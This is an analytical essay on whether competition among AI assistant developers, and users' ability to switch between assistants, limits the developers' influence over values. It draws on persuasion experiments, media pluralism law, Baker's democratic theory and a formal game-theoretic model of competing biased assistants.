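# Market competition and user exit as checks on AI developers' influence over values

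## How assistants influence values, and the argument that competition makes this harmless

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that people ask for information, advice and help. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 150 million for Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. An assistant's developer is the company that trains its model and decides how the assistant should behave. Many of the questions people ask have a moral or political side, such as whether to report a colleague, how much they owe an ageing parent, or what to make of a strike or a new tax. The answers may affect what users think is good, right or worth doing. This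 effect is the assistant's value influence, whether or not the developer intends it.

Only a few companies train the leading models, and some people worry that those companies have too much influence over what everyone else believes. A common reply from economics is that rival assistants differ, users can switch, and a developer will lose users if it pushes values they dislike. Whether this reply works depends on several facts about markets, models and users, and on a question in political philosophy about what competition can excuse.

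### How values enter an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and values can enter at each one. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, so it picks up the outlooks in that text. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, points out that such varied text should in theory let a model express a wide range of opinions. Early models did, and users could easily get them to repeat the toxic ones.

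Developers train assistants on preferences. People compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the second model would score highly. Some developers use another AI model to make some of the comparisons, judging answers against written principles. Either way, the assistant is trained on somebody's idea of what makes an answer fair, polite or harmful.

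Those ideas increasingly come from a written document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. It sets out, for instance, how the assistant should handle contested political questions or dangerous requests. The document has no effect until the developer uses it to guide raters, to grade responses with AI or to create training examples, and the finished assistant may still not match it. The last layer is the system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Developers can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, as xAI did with Grok in 2025.

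Outsiders can rarely tell what caused a given slant in an assistant's answers. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) compared six assistants before Sweden's 2026 election. They warn against treating a political pattern in the answers as the model's underlying ideology, because the pattern may come from safety policies, system instructions, the mix of training data or decisions in post-training (the training that follows the first stage). Some of an assistant's influence on values may therefore be unintended.

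### Experiments on influence

The early evidence came from writing tools. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two received suggested sentences from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had steered with hidden instructions to favour social media in one group and oppose it in the other. In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society, against 35% of the unaided group. The two models shifted opinion by 0.22 and 0.19 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small.

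Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, studied the question again with newer models in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some of them with suggestions from a model set up to favour it. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who saw suggestions ended nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the opinions of those who wrote alone. This held even for the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the same arguments as a plain list before writing and moved less, so the information in the suggestions cannot fully explain the shift.

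In the other experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers recorded each person's opinions weeks beforehand. This let them measure how individuals changed, which the earlier designs could not do. Opinions on the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking again moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not change. The team measured only short-term effects. Mor Naaman, one of its members, argues in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that small shifts across many people could still matter, since 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

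Conversation has larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which stance to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

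The same experiments suggest that a developer's post-training choices can affect a model's persuasiveness more than a large increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times more computing power in training would add about 1.6 points of persuasive effect. Of two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different post-training, the later was 3.5 points more persuasive. OpenAI may not have intended this increase. Developers control post-training, and outsiders see little of it.

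*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, is the best evidence so far on how long such effects last. It compared several models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The models were more persuasive than all three groups, and beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, one model raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

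In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to take a side. The effects look smaller in ordinary use, where assistants have no such instruction. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which 1,912 people read about two episodes of American protest, either in GPT-4o's default summaries or in Wikipedia. Those who read the default summaries had more liberal opinions of the events than those who read Wikipedia. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, said the difference was roughly that between a moderate stance and a somewhat liberal one. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on behaviour. Participants rated an AI adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than a human one, but they donated about the same amount whether they had consulted the AI, a person or nobody.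 This result may differ from that of the Save the Children test because a fundraiser is trying to get a donation and an adviser need not be.

Few experiments address values directly. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending after talking with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. The value-framed chatbots changed people's budget choices, which were policy decisions made on the spot.

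Teng and colleagues came closest to testing moral values. Their 53 participants, mostly young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot pressed for leniency if a participant's initial rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below. When it pressed for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. When it pressed for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

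The title's claim of "lasting changes in human moral values" is a large one to base on this experiment. Only 26 people contributed to the strictness result. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme first answers tend to drift when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this drift out. The averages they give for the neutral conversations don't show whether that is right, because they combine high and low first ratings, whose opposite drifts would cancel out. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts followed the chatbot only weakly and inconsistently. The experiment does support the claim that a short conversation can change someone's verdict on a particular case for at least two weeks.

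Nobody has yet shown that assistants change people's values in a lasting way. People can change their opinions about policy without changing their values. For example, a person who learns that a tax would raise less than expected may turn against it without caring about anything new. The Hackenburg experiments could well have changed opinions in this way, since the most persuasive models were those that made the most checkable claims in a conversation. Nobody has followed people who consult the same assistant every day for years, either. The effect of one conversation mostly fades, but Hackenburg and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound it.

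Ben Tappin, who worked on both of the Hackenburg studies, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done otherwise. A chatbot may look like a strong influence compared with no information but a weak one compared with a web search or a partisan advertisement. When users can choose between assistants, it also matters how a person's views would differ after a year with Gemini instead of ChatGPT, which none of these experiments measures. If the difference is small, switching assistants would do little to change the influence on a user's views.

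These gaps weaken the worry but do not remove it. Developers have the means to shift opinion, and default answers already shift it a little without anyone trying. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues add that the danger would remain even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, because its suppliers could still sway a public dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

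### Exit, voice and the six premises

The usual terms for discussing competition as a check come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, its customers or members can stop using it or move to a rival, which Hirschman called exit. They can also try to change it by complaint, protest, argument or vote, which he called voice. Someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription and takes up Claude is using exit, while someone who writes to OpenAI about a slanted answer, or campaigns for a law on the subject, is using voice. Exit is easy and impersonal, but the firm has to guess why the customer left. Voice takes more effort, but it lets customers explain the reason. Hirschman thought that easy exit could sometimes weaken voice.

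Users can also switch partially from one assistant to another. A person can keep ChatGPT and Gemini on the same phone, ask both the same question, and gradually send more questions to one of them. Economists call using two or more rival services during the same period multi-homing.

With these terms, the argument that competition makes developers' influence harmless needs six premises:

1. There are enough developers, and they act independently of one another.
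2. Their assistants differ in values.
3. Users can leave. The switching cost, meaning whatever a user loses or must spend in order to change assistants, is low enough to bear.
4. Users notice value influence, and some leave because they reject it. This is informed exit, as opposed to leaving over price, speed or a missing feature.
5. Departures push developers to behave better.
6. Whatever influence remains needs no further accountability.

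People who appeal to competition seldom say which of at least three conclusions they are drawing, and each depends on different premises. The first is that influence is dispersed, so no single developer shapes the outlook of a whole population. This requires independent developers whose assistants really differ, and users spread among them, but it does not require anyone to switch. If a country's people divided evenly among ten assistants with different outlooks and never switched, no developer would directly sway the majority, although each person might absorb a great deal from one company.

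A different conclusion is that competition disciplines influence, because fear of losing users stops developers from pushing values that users reject. This depends less on the number of firms than on the threat that users will leave. Even a developer with most of the market might be careful if its users could quickly switch to a good rival. But users can't leave in response to influence they don't notice, so the claim depends heavily on informed exit. It also requires developers to understand why users left.

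The third conclusion is that users consent to the influence. A person who knows an assistant's outlook, has a decent alternative and stays anyway has arguably accepted the influence, much as the reader of a partisan newspaper accepts its slant. This consent depends on the user's knowledge and real choice, not on how the developer behaves. It also covers only the person who gives it. If an assistant shifts its users' votes, their neighbours live under the resulting laws without having agreed to the influence.

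This is why the sixth premise has to be separate. Political accountability is the power of the people affected, as equals, to demand reasons from a decision-maker and to overrule or remove it. Someone could accept that influence over values is dispersed, disciplined and consented to, and still hold that the public is owed that power over companies whose products affect how people vote and what they think is right. Anyone making the competition argument therefore has to explain why the public is not owed it.

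### Who relies on the argument

Few writers defend all six premises together. More often they rely on part of the argument, and the more careful ones say where it is weak.

*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies mainly on market discipline to dispute the view that whoever first builds a highly general AI will decide its values. It argues that companies usually give customers what they want, that those which do not generally lose to those which do, and that market forces and regulation were already shaping products such as GPT-4. On this view, developers' own values play a relatively minor part, provided that engineers can solve the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. The essay concludes that people who care about the values of future AI should worry less about the character of particular company leaders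 and more about market structures and institutions.

The essay concedes that training and running AI brings large economies of scale, so development will probably concentrate in a few firms, and competitors will then find it harder to unseat a leader. It also concedes that a government might monopolise the field, and that developers may become rich enough to hold disproportionate social and political power. A commenter went further on this last point, suggesting that powerful AI could upset even the state's monopoly on force. The author thinks these points justify some concern about developers' motives but do not overturn the conclusion. However, the essay's argument relies heavily on regulation, which is a form of accountability beyond the market, so it does not support the premise that no such accountability is needed.

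Frazier (2026) makes the economic case more directly in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute. Frazier argues that without competition, companies face too little pressure to align their products with what consumers want and with society's wider interests. The main historical example is Western Union, which absorbed its rivals in the American telegraph business and then charged high prices for poor service. For an AI market to do better, Frazier writes, consumers must understand the risks and benefits of what they choose and have a diverse range of models to choose from. These two conditions correspond roughly to the premises that users notice and that assistants differ, though Frazier is referring to diversity in capability, safety and price. Public evidence about error rates or security records is much easier to find than evidence about how an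 assistant influences its users' values.

Frazier thinks the information available to consumers is improving but calls the diversity condition "far from satisfied", at least for consumer assistants. There are only faint signs that new entrants are changing this, and the industry will tend towards concentration as long as success depends on scale. The essay therefore proposes public remedies, including open datasets, shared research and publicly funded computing. Frazier also grants that more laboratories at the frontier could raise the risk of the worst outcomes, such as loss of control over an AI system or the theft of a model, but still defends competition on the grounds that a competitive market can at least correct itself, whereas concentration is certain to bring stagnation.

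Peter reaches a related position despite being much more critical of the industry and having little faith in the large companies. Most organisations can't retrain a model from scratch, but newer methods can adjust an existing one cheaply. Communities, governments or associations of doctors could use these methods to produce assistants that reflect their own norms and sources, which would disperse influence among many groups instead of a few. Peter also acknowledges that the original training data still shapes the output, that developers may make their models harder to readjust, and that serving a large public takes costly infrastructure.

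Frazier and the forum essay's author both assume that what customers want exists before the product and shapes it. That is reasonable for price or speed, but the experiments cast some doubt on it for values, because an assistant may be shaping the preferences by which its users judge it. A user whose views have drifted towards an assistant's outlook has less reason to leave, and would appear in the developer's sales figures as a satisfied customer.

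## Pluralism across the market and pluralism within one person's life

The claim that competition produces pluralism can mean that the market offers many outlooks, that each person encounters many outlooks, or that a single product contains many outlooks. Any of these can be true without the others. Defenders of competition usually cite the number of rival companies, which shows at most that the market offers many outlooks.

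### Three towns

Suppose the town of Ashby has 10,000 people and four AI assistants, each from a different company and with a different moral and political outlook. Each assistant has 2,500 users, and nobody consults more than one. Barton has the same population and the same four assistants, but everyone there takes each serious question to all four. Any measure of concentration based on market shares gives the two towns the same score, because each assistant has a quarter of the use in both, even though a person in Barton regularly hears four outlooks and a person in Ashby hears only one.

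Suppose one company adjusts its assistant to favour a yes vote in a referendum, and that this would persuade 4% of people who relied on that assistant alone. In Ashby, the company gains 100 votes from its 2,500 users. If the effect on each person in Barton is a quarter as large, because they take only a quarter of their advice from that assistant, the company persuades 1% of 10,000 people, which is also 100 votes. Using several assistants therefore doesn't necessarily reduce a company's total influence, and may only spread it over more people. But Barton's residents can compare the slanted answer with three others, which should make the slant easier to notice and discount, so the company would probably gain fewer than 100 votes there.

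In a third town, Carby, one assistant has the whole market, and its developer has trained it to answer every contested question by setting out the same four outlooks fairly. Carby looks the worst on market figures, but its residents hear as many outlooks as Barton's do, with less effort. They lack protection against the developer, however, which chose the four outlooks and could drop one at any time.

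Real users fall somewhere between Ashby and Barton, depending on how many of them use more than one assistant. Even that number can overstate the variety of moral views people hear, because someone who uses one assistant for programming and another for personal advice gets a moral outlook from only one of them.

### External and internal pluralism in media law

Broadcasting law has long dealt with a similar problem. Media lawyers distinguish external pluralism, which means many suppliers with different outlooks, from internal pluralism, which means different outlooks within a single supplier's product. The comparison with AI is becoming closer, since one in five British adults now use AI tools such as ChatGPT to keep up with the news, according to *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

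Germany's limit on television audience share is an example of external pluralism. Section 60 of the German states' media treaty, *Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen* ("securing diversity of opinion in television"), lets a company run any number of national channels unless this gives it dominant power over opinion. The law presumes such power once the company's channels average 30% of the audience over a year. The threshold is 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its combined influence across television and related markets matches that of a broadcaster with 30%.

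Under German law, a company with dominant power can't obtain more licences or buy more stakes in broadcasters. It has to sell holdings, reduce its position in the related market, or take measures to secure diversity on its own channels, such as giving airtime to independent third parties. If it doesn't, regulators revoke licences without compensation until the dominance ends. The law thus accepts some internal pluralism as a substitute for external pluralism.

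The limit is based on television viewers, so it doesn't cap an AI assistant's share of users. Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs the commission that monitors media concentration in Germany, argues in *Social Media, KI & Co* (2025) that the threats to diversity of opinion now extend well beyond broadcasting.

British law relies more on internal pluralism. Section 320 of the Communications Act 2003 bars most television and radio services from broadcasting their provider's own views on political or industrial controversies or current public policy. It also requires television and national radio services to treat these matters with "due impartiality". Under Ofcom's *Due impartiality and due accuracy*, "due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. Presenters of non-news programmes may voice their own opinions if the programme, or a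 series taken as a whole, adequately represents other viewpoints. On major controversies, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views in each programme or in clearly linked ones.

A recent dispute shows how easily people confuse the two approaches. In October 2026 an MP told Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, that the regulator was too lenient with GB News, a channel that critics accuse of right-wing bias. Cheshire encouraged two of the critics to set up a left-wing version of it. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, objects that Cheshire seems not to understand the law, which places the duty of impartiality on individual services. Ofcom defends its approach by distinguishing news from current affairs and citing its duty to protect free expression. Like the competition argument, Cheshire's remark answers a complaint about one supplier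 by pointing to the possibility of another. A left-wing channel would widen the range on offer, but it would not change what people who watched only GB News heard.

The European Court of Human Rights considered how the two approaches fit together in *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022). In 2012, Moldova's broadcasting regulator had revoked the licence of NIT, a national television channel, after finding that its news favoured the opposition Communists and gave the people it criticised no chance to respond. The Court found, by fourteen votes to three, no violation of freedom of expression. It held that effective external pluralism might compensate for a lack of internal pluralism at one broadcaster, but that having several channels was not enough. Their content as a whole had to reflect, as far as possible, the variety of opinion in society. NIT still had to follow the rules even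 though there were four other national broadcasters.

The three dissenting judges thought it highly relevant that NIT appeared to be the only national channel giving prominence to the country's only opposition party (Voorhoof, 2022). Closing it therefore reduced pluralism overall. A balance rule for AI assistants could have a similar effect. If every assistant had to present the same views in the same proportions, users would have fewer distinct outlooks to choose from.

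German and British law both regulate what broadcasters supply, but neither requires anyone to listen to more than one source. In both Ashby and Barton, four companies with 25% each would all be below Germany's ordinary 30% limit. An impartiality duty would do more for Ashby, because people who consulted only one assistant would still get several views from it.

### Baker's case for dispersed control

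Even if everyone in Carby is delighted with the town's only assistant, the American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker offers a reason to object. In *Media Concentration and Democracy*, Baker (2006) argues that citizens have equal votes because each has an equal claim to take part in governing, whether or not equal votes produce better policy. Public opinion affects both how people vote and how officials use their power, and it forms largely through the media. Baker concludes that the same equality should apply to the power to shape opinion, so control of the media should be spread as widely as practical. He calls this the democratic distribution principle and describes it as "an end in itself".

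Consumer satisfaction doesn't answer this argument, because Baker's objection is about who holds power, not the quality of the product. A ruler whose subjects are all content is still not democratic. *Media Concentration*, an earlier article (Baker 2002), applies this reasoning to competition law. If dispersed media power is part of what makes a society democratic, it hardly matters whether concentration also makes the market inefficient.

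Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn studied newspaper editorials on Supreme Court decisions before and after five mergers, and found no systematic loss of diversity. Baker replies in *Viewpoint diversity and media ownership* that the number of independent sources matters more than the measured diversity of their views, and that how views come to be similar or different also matters. By this reasoning, four independent developers would be better than one even if their assistants gave much the same answers.

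Baker also makes a more practical argument. Concentrated media ownership gives an owner the chance to seize political power, a risk called the "Berlusconi effect" after the Italian media magnate who became prime minister. Baker thinks no democracy should accept this risk, even if nobody has yet abused such a position, just as the designers of a nuclear power plant should guard against disasters that haven't happened.

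Baker acknowledges limits to the principle. Mass media need a few people to speak to many, so complete equality of influence is neither possible nor desirable. Democracy also needs a discussion that includes the whole society, and a large number of separate outlets could break this up. Baker treats both dispersed control and common discussion as requirements and accepts compromises between them. Ashby does better than Carby on dispersal, but its four groups of users may have little in common to discuss. Barton does reasonably well on both requirements.

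In a review that shares the title of Baker's book, *Media Concentration and Democracy*, Niehoff objects that Baker offers too little evidence to justify major policy changes and too readily dismisses the internet's effect on media scarcity. The demand for evidence is fair when someone proposes a particular legal limit, because the limit will have drawbacks. It is a weaker objection to the principle itself, since few people think equal votes need statistical support.

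A bigger difficulty is that Baker's argument applies only partly to AI assistants. Groups use newspapers and channels to speak to the rest of society, and Baker wants members of every group to have media that are in some sense "their own". An assistant mostly answers one person at a time, so dispersing control of assistants would not give groups a public voice in the same way. The concern about an owner's power over public opinion still applies, but its seriousness depends on how much assistants change what people think.

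### Three forms of pluralism in one model

AI researchers have often asked how a single model could serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways to do this, and later researchers have widely adopted its terms. A question such as whether people should give up work to care for an ageing parent helps show how the three differ.

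- **Overton pluralism** takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, let *W(x)* be the set of all reasonable answers, meaning those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or with support from significant parts of the population. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it covers everything in *W(x)*. The assistant would set out the case for family care, the case for professional care, and any other reasonable view.
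- **Steerable pluralism** means that when someone specifies a perspective *a*, the model's answer to *x* faithfully reflects *a*. If a user asked for a Confucian answer, the assistant would reason from duties to one's parents.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population favoured professional care, so would 60% of the assistant's replies.

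Of these, only Overton pluralism shows each person several outlooks by default. If 10,000 people each put the question once to a distributionally pluralistic assistant, the answers would vary across the town, but each person would see only one. This would reproduce the situation in Ashby within a single product. However, Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as when researchers want to test a survey, and suggest Overton pluralism for advice.

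Under each form, someone must also make a difficult decision about which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population the model should copy. A badly drawn Overton window can make a weak position seem as credible as stronger ones, and a model that imitates a group may reduce it to a stereotype. A model that copies a population will repeat harmful opinions if they are common in that population. When the developer makes these decisions alone, its users are in the same position as the people of Carby.

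Sorensen and colleagues also presented early evidence that standard post-training may reduce distributional pluralism. This fits Peter's observation that early models expressed a wide range of opinions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained only to predict text partly match the spread of opinion in that text. The review also mentions an argument that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

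Researchers have since tried to build these properties into systems. In 2024 Feng and colleagues introduced Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with models of particular communities and uses another model to summarise the results. With this design, outside groups could supply the views, but whoever ran the summarising model would still decide how much of each view reached the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler method, which trains a single model, even a small one, to give several perspectives itself.

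It is hard to tell whether such systems work. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each form of pluralism needs its own kind of evidence. A model may change its answer when a user mentions a religion, yet still represent that religion inaccurately. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how faithfully models followed different organisations' decision policies. In one domain, the models' decisions were about equally accurate, even though their reasoning matched the policy to very different degrees. An assistant could therefore give answers that suit a user's stated outlook while applying other values, and the difference might appear only in an unusual case.

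### The sorting objection

When companies sell assistants with different outlooks, or a single assistant can adopt any outlook, people may choose the one they already hold. Ashby's conservatives would then consult a conservative assistant and its socialists a socialist one. The town would remain as varied as before and every company would have satisfied customers, but each person would hear only their own outlook and have it confirmed.

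Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, argues that companies have little commercial incentive to make a personal assistant that disagrees, because people like having their beliefs confirmed and find being challenged tiring. Joshi warns that heavy users could end up in a "filter bubble of one". Regulators would struggle to prevent this, because the user and the assistant create a conversation together, and checking its diversity would mean inspecting very private exchanges. Joshi concludes that users will largely have to demand a wider range of views themselves. An assistant trained to please may also drift towards its user's opinions without being asked.

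How much this prediction matters depends on how people choose an assistant. Many may pick one because it is cheap, good at programming or already on their phone. They would still hear one outlook from it, but they might not share that outlook, in which case the assistant would draw them away from their views instead of confirming them. People also talk to relatives and colleagues and follow the news, so few would depend on an assistant for every opinion they heard. Sorting would matter more if assistants replaced many of these sources.

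A defender of competition can reply that a chosen outlook is the user's own. Someone who asks for Catholic advice about marriage is no more a victim of influence than someone who consults a priest. People have always chosen newspapers, churches and friends partly for their outlook, and it would be disrespectful to force them to hear the other side. Baker would accept much of this. Baker wants groups to be able to work out what they think in their own media, and in *Two Misplaced Objections* rejects "illiberal attempts to control people's media consumption".

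Like consent, the reply depends on the user knowing the assistant's outlook and having a real choice. It doesn't work for someone who chose the assistant for its price, or whose employer supplied it, because that person never chose the outlook. It also stops working if the developer changes the outlook, because users who accepted the old one haven't necessarily accepted the new one.

Users may also be unable to see what they are choosing. Baker argues that media sellers know much better than buyers whether an owner's or advertiser's interests have "adulterated" the content. The problem is probably worse with assistants because users mostly see only their own conversations, whereas readers of a partisan newspaper all see the same front page and can discuss its slant.

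The case is harder when the assistant has helped form the preference that now leads the user to keep it. An outlook that came from outside can still be a person's own, since most people get many of their convictions from parents, teachers and friends. The reply fails more clearly when the influence worked only because the user was unaware of it, and the user would reject the resulting view if they learned where it came from.

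Finally, a choice can be entirely the user's own and still affect other people. Baker compares this to pollution. The media a person consumes can lead them to vote more or less wisely, which helps or harms others, but the price doesn't reflect these effects. Even a perfectly competitive market will therefore supply too much of what harms other people and too little of what helps them.

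## When rivalry among self-interested developers serves users: the formal results

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical version of the claim that competition disciplines developers. They proved that a user who can choose among several biased assistants may do almost as well as one whose assistant shares their goals exactly, even if every developer is trying to steer the user for its own ends. The result requires the developers' biases to offset one another, and it rests on assumptions about users that may fail if developers influence users' values.

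### The game

The user, whom Collina and colleagues call Alice, has to choose an action. Which action is best depends on facts she doesn't know, called the state of the world. The assistants have information about the state. Each developer also has a stake in what Alice does, such as wanting her to prescribe its drug or vote for its candidate. The game has four steps:

1. Every developer commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will reply to anything Alice might say, given what the assistant knows. In practice, this means training a model and releasing it.
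2. Alice learns the rules, works out how well she would do on average with each assistant, and picks the best one.
3. She talks to that assistant and updates her beliefs about the state.
4. She takes the action that now looks best to her, and she and the developers receive their payoffs.

In this game, a developer's payoff depends on what Alice does, whether or not she used its assistant. For example, a drug company gains when a doctor prescribes its drug, even if a rival's assistant recommended it. The developers therefore compete to influence what Alice does rather than to win her subscription.

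The game builds on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics. An assistant can't systematically fool Alice, because she knows its rule and discounts what it tells her, but it can still steer her by withholding information or being vague. Collina and colleagues ask how well she does in a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own rule.

### The market alignment condition and the guarantee

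Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value Alice places on taking action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the value that developer *i* places on her taking it. All values lie between 0 and 1. The market alignment condition holds with error *ε* if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and together summing to one, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

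In words, some weighted average of the developers' goals, moved up or down by a constant, never differs from Alice's goals by more than *ε*. No single developer's goals have to be close to hers. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers all belong to drug companies. Each company wants patients to be treated well but also wants to sell its own drug. If every relevant company has an assistant on the market, the commercial biases cancel and the average of the companies' goals is the doctor's goal.

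Let *V* be the average utility Alice would get from a developer whose goals were exactly hers. The paper's Theorem 6 states that Alice gets at least *V* − 2*ε* in every Nash equilibrium of the game.

To prove this, suppose that Alice gets less than *V* − 2*ε* in some equilibrium. Any developer could then win her over by switching to the conversation rule that is best for her, which would give her *V*. In equilibrium, no developer gains by switching, so every developer must like the present outcome at least as much as the outcome in which Alice gets *V*. The same must then be true of the weighted average of their goals. But that average, apart from the constant, is always within *ε* of Alice's own utility. Writing E for the average value of something in the present equilibrium, and E* for its average value after the switch:

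*V* − *c* − *ε* ≤ E*[Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ] ≤ E[*u*] − *c* + *ε*

The constant cancels, leaving E[*u*] ≥ *V* − 2*ε*, which contradicts the starting assumption. Informally, Alice can do badly only if this suits every developer at once, which is impossible when their biases offset one another.

Collina and colleagues proved the same bound for a user who consults every assistant, as the people of Barton do, provided that a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action. They also proved a looser bound for a user who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a worse option.

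### Opposed and shared biases

Suppose Alice must choose between family care and professional care for her ageing father. If his illness progresses slowly, she values family care at 0.8 and professional care at 0.5. One developer, Ward, is biased towards professional care and values the two options at 0.6 and 0.7. Another, Hearth, is biased towards family care and values them at 1.0 and 0.3. The developers' values average 0.8 for family care and 0.5 for professional care, the same as Alice's, so *ε* is zero in this state.

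If a second company with Ward's values replaces Hearth, every weighted average is 0.6 for family care and 0.7 for professional care, which is 0.2 too low for the first and 0.2 too high for the second. Adding a constant would reduce one error only by increasing the other, so *ε* is 0.2 and the theorem allows Alice to lose 0.4. She would lose only 0.3 by making the wrong choice, so the theorem guarantees her nothing. Collina and colleagues note that the weights need not sum to one, but even giving both companies a weight of zero, which is the best option, only lowers *ε* to 0.15 and still allows her to lose the full 0.3.

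Alice wouldn't need advice if she knew how the illness would progress, so the example needs a second state to show how rivalry helps her. Suppose the illness is equally likely to progress slowly or fast, and the assistants can tell which from the medical records.

| | Slow illness: family care | Slow illness: professional care | Fast illness: family care | Fast illness: professional care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
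| Alice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ward | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Hearth | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The developers' average still equals Alice's values everywhere. Without advice, she would choose family care and get 0.65 on average. If she knew the state, she would choose family care for a slow illness and professional care for a fast one, and get 0.70.

If Hearth were the only developer, its assistant would tell Alice nothing, because she already chooses what Hearth prefers. If Ward were the only one, its assistant would recommend professional care whenever the illness was fast and also in a third of the slow cases. It could not recommend care more often, because the recommendation already leaves Alice indifferent between the two options. Assuming she follows it, she again averages 0.65, so neither monopolist's assistant would benefit her.

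When a single biased adviser knows the facts, its advice is often of limited value to the user. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied a user who must guess a series of yes-or-no facts and an AI system that wants as many guesses as possible to be "yes". If the facts are independent, the advice that best serves the system leaves the user no better off than no advice. If the facts are related, the user can gain something, but never more than half of what they would have got alone.

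With both Ward and Hearth on the market, the only stable outcome is that Alice learns the truth and gets the full 0.70. If she used Hearth's assistant and learned nothing, Ward would average 0.45, but it could win her over and get 0.70 by being completely honest. If she used Ward's slanted assistant, Hearth would average about 0.58 and could also get 0.70 by being honest. With two copies of Ward, however, each averages about 0.72 from the slanted advice and would get only 0.70 by being honest, so neither has a reason to improve and Alice stays at 0.65.

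The example also shows that Alice needs developers whose values differ from hers in opposite directions. It isn't enough for the assistants' values to differ from one another. A company that valued the options at 0.4 and 0.9 in the slow case would differ from Ward but lean the same way, so it would not offset Ward's bias.

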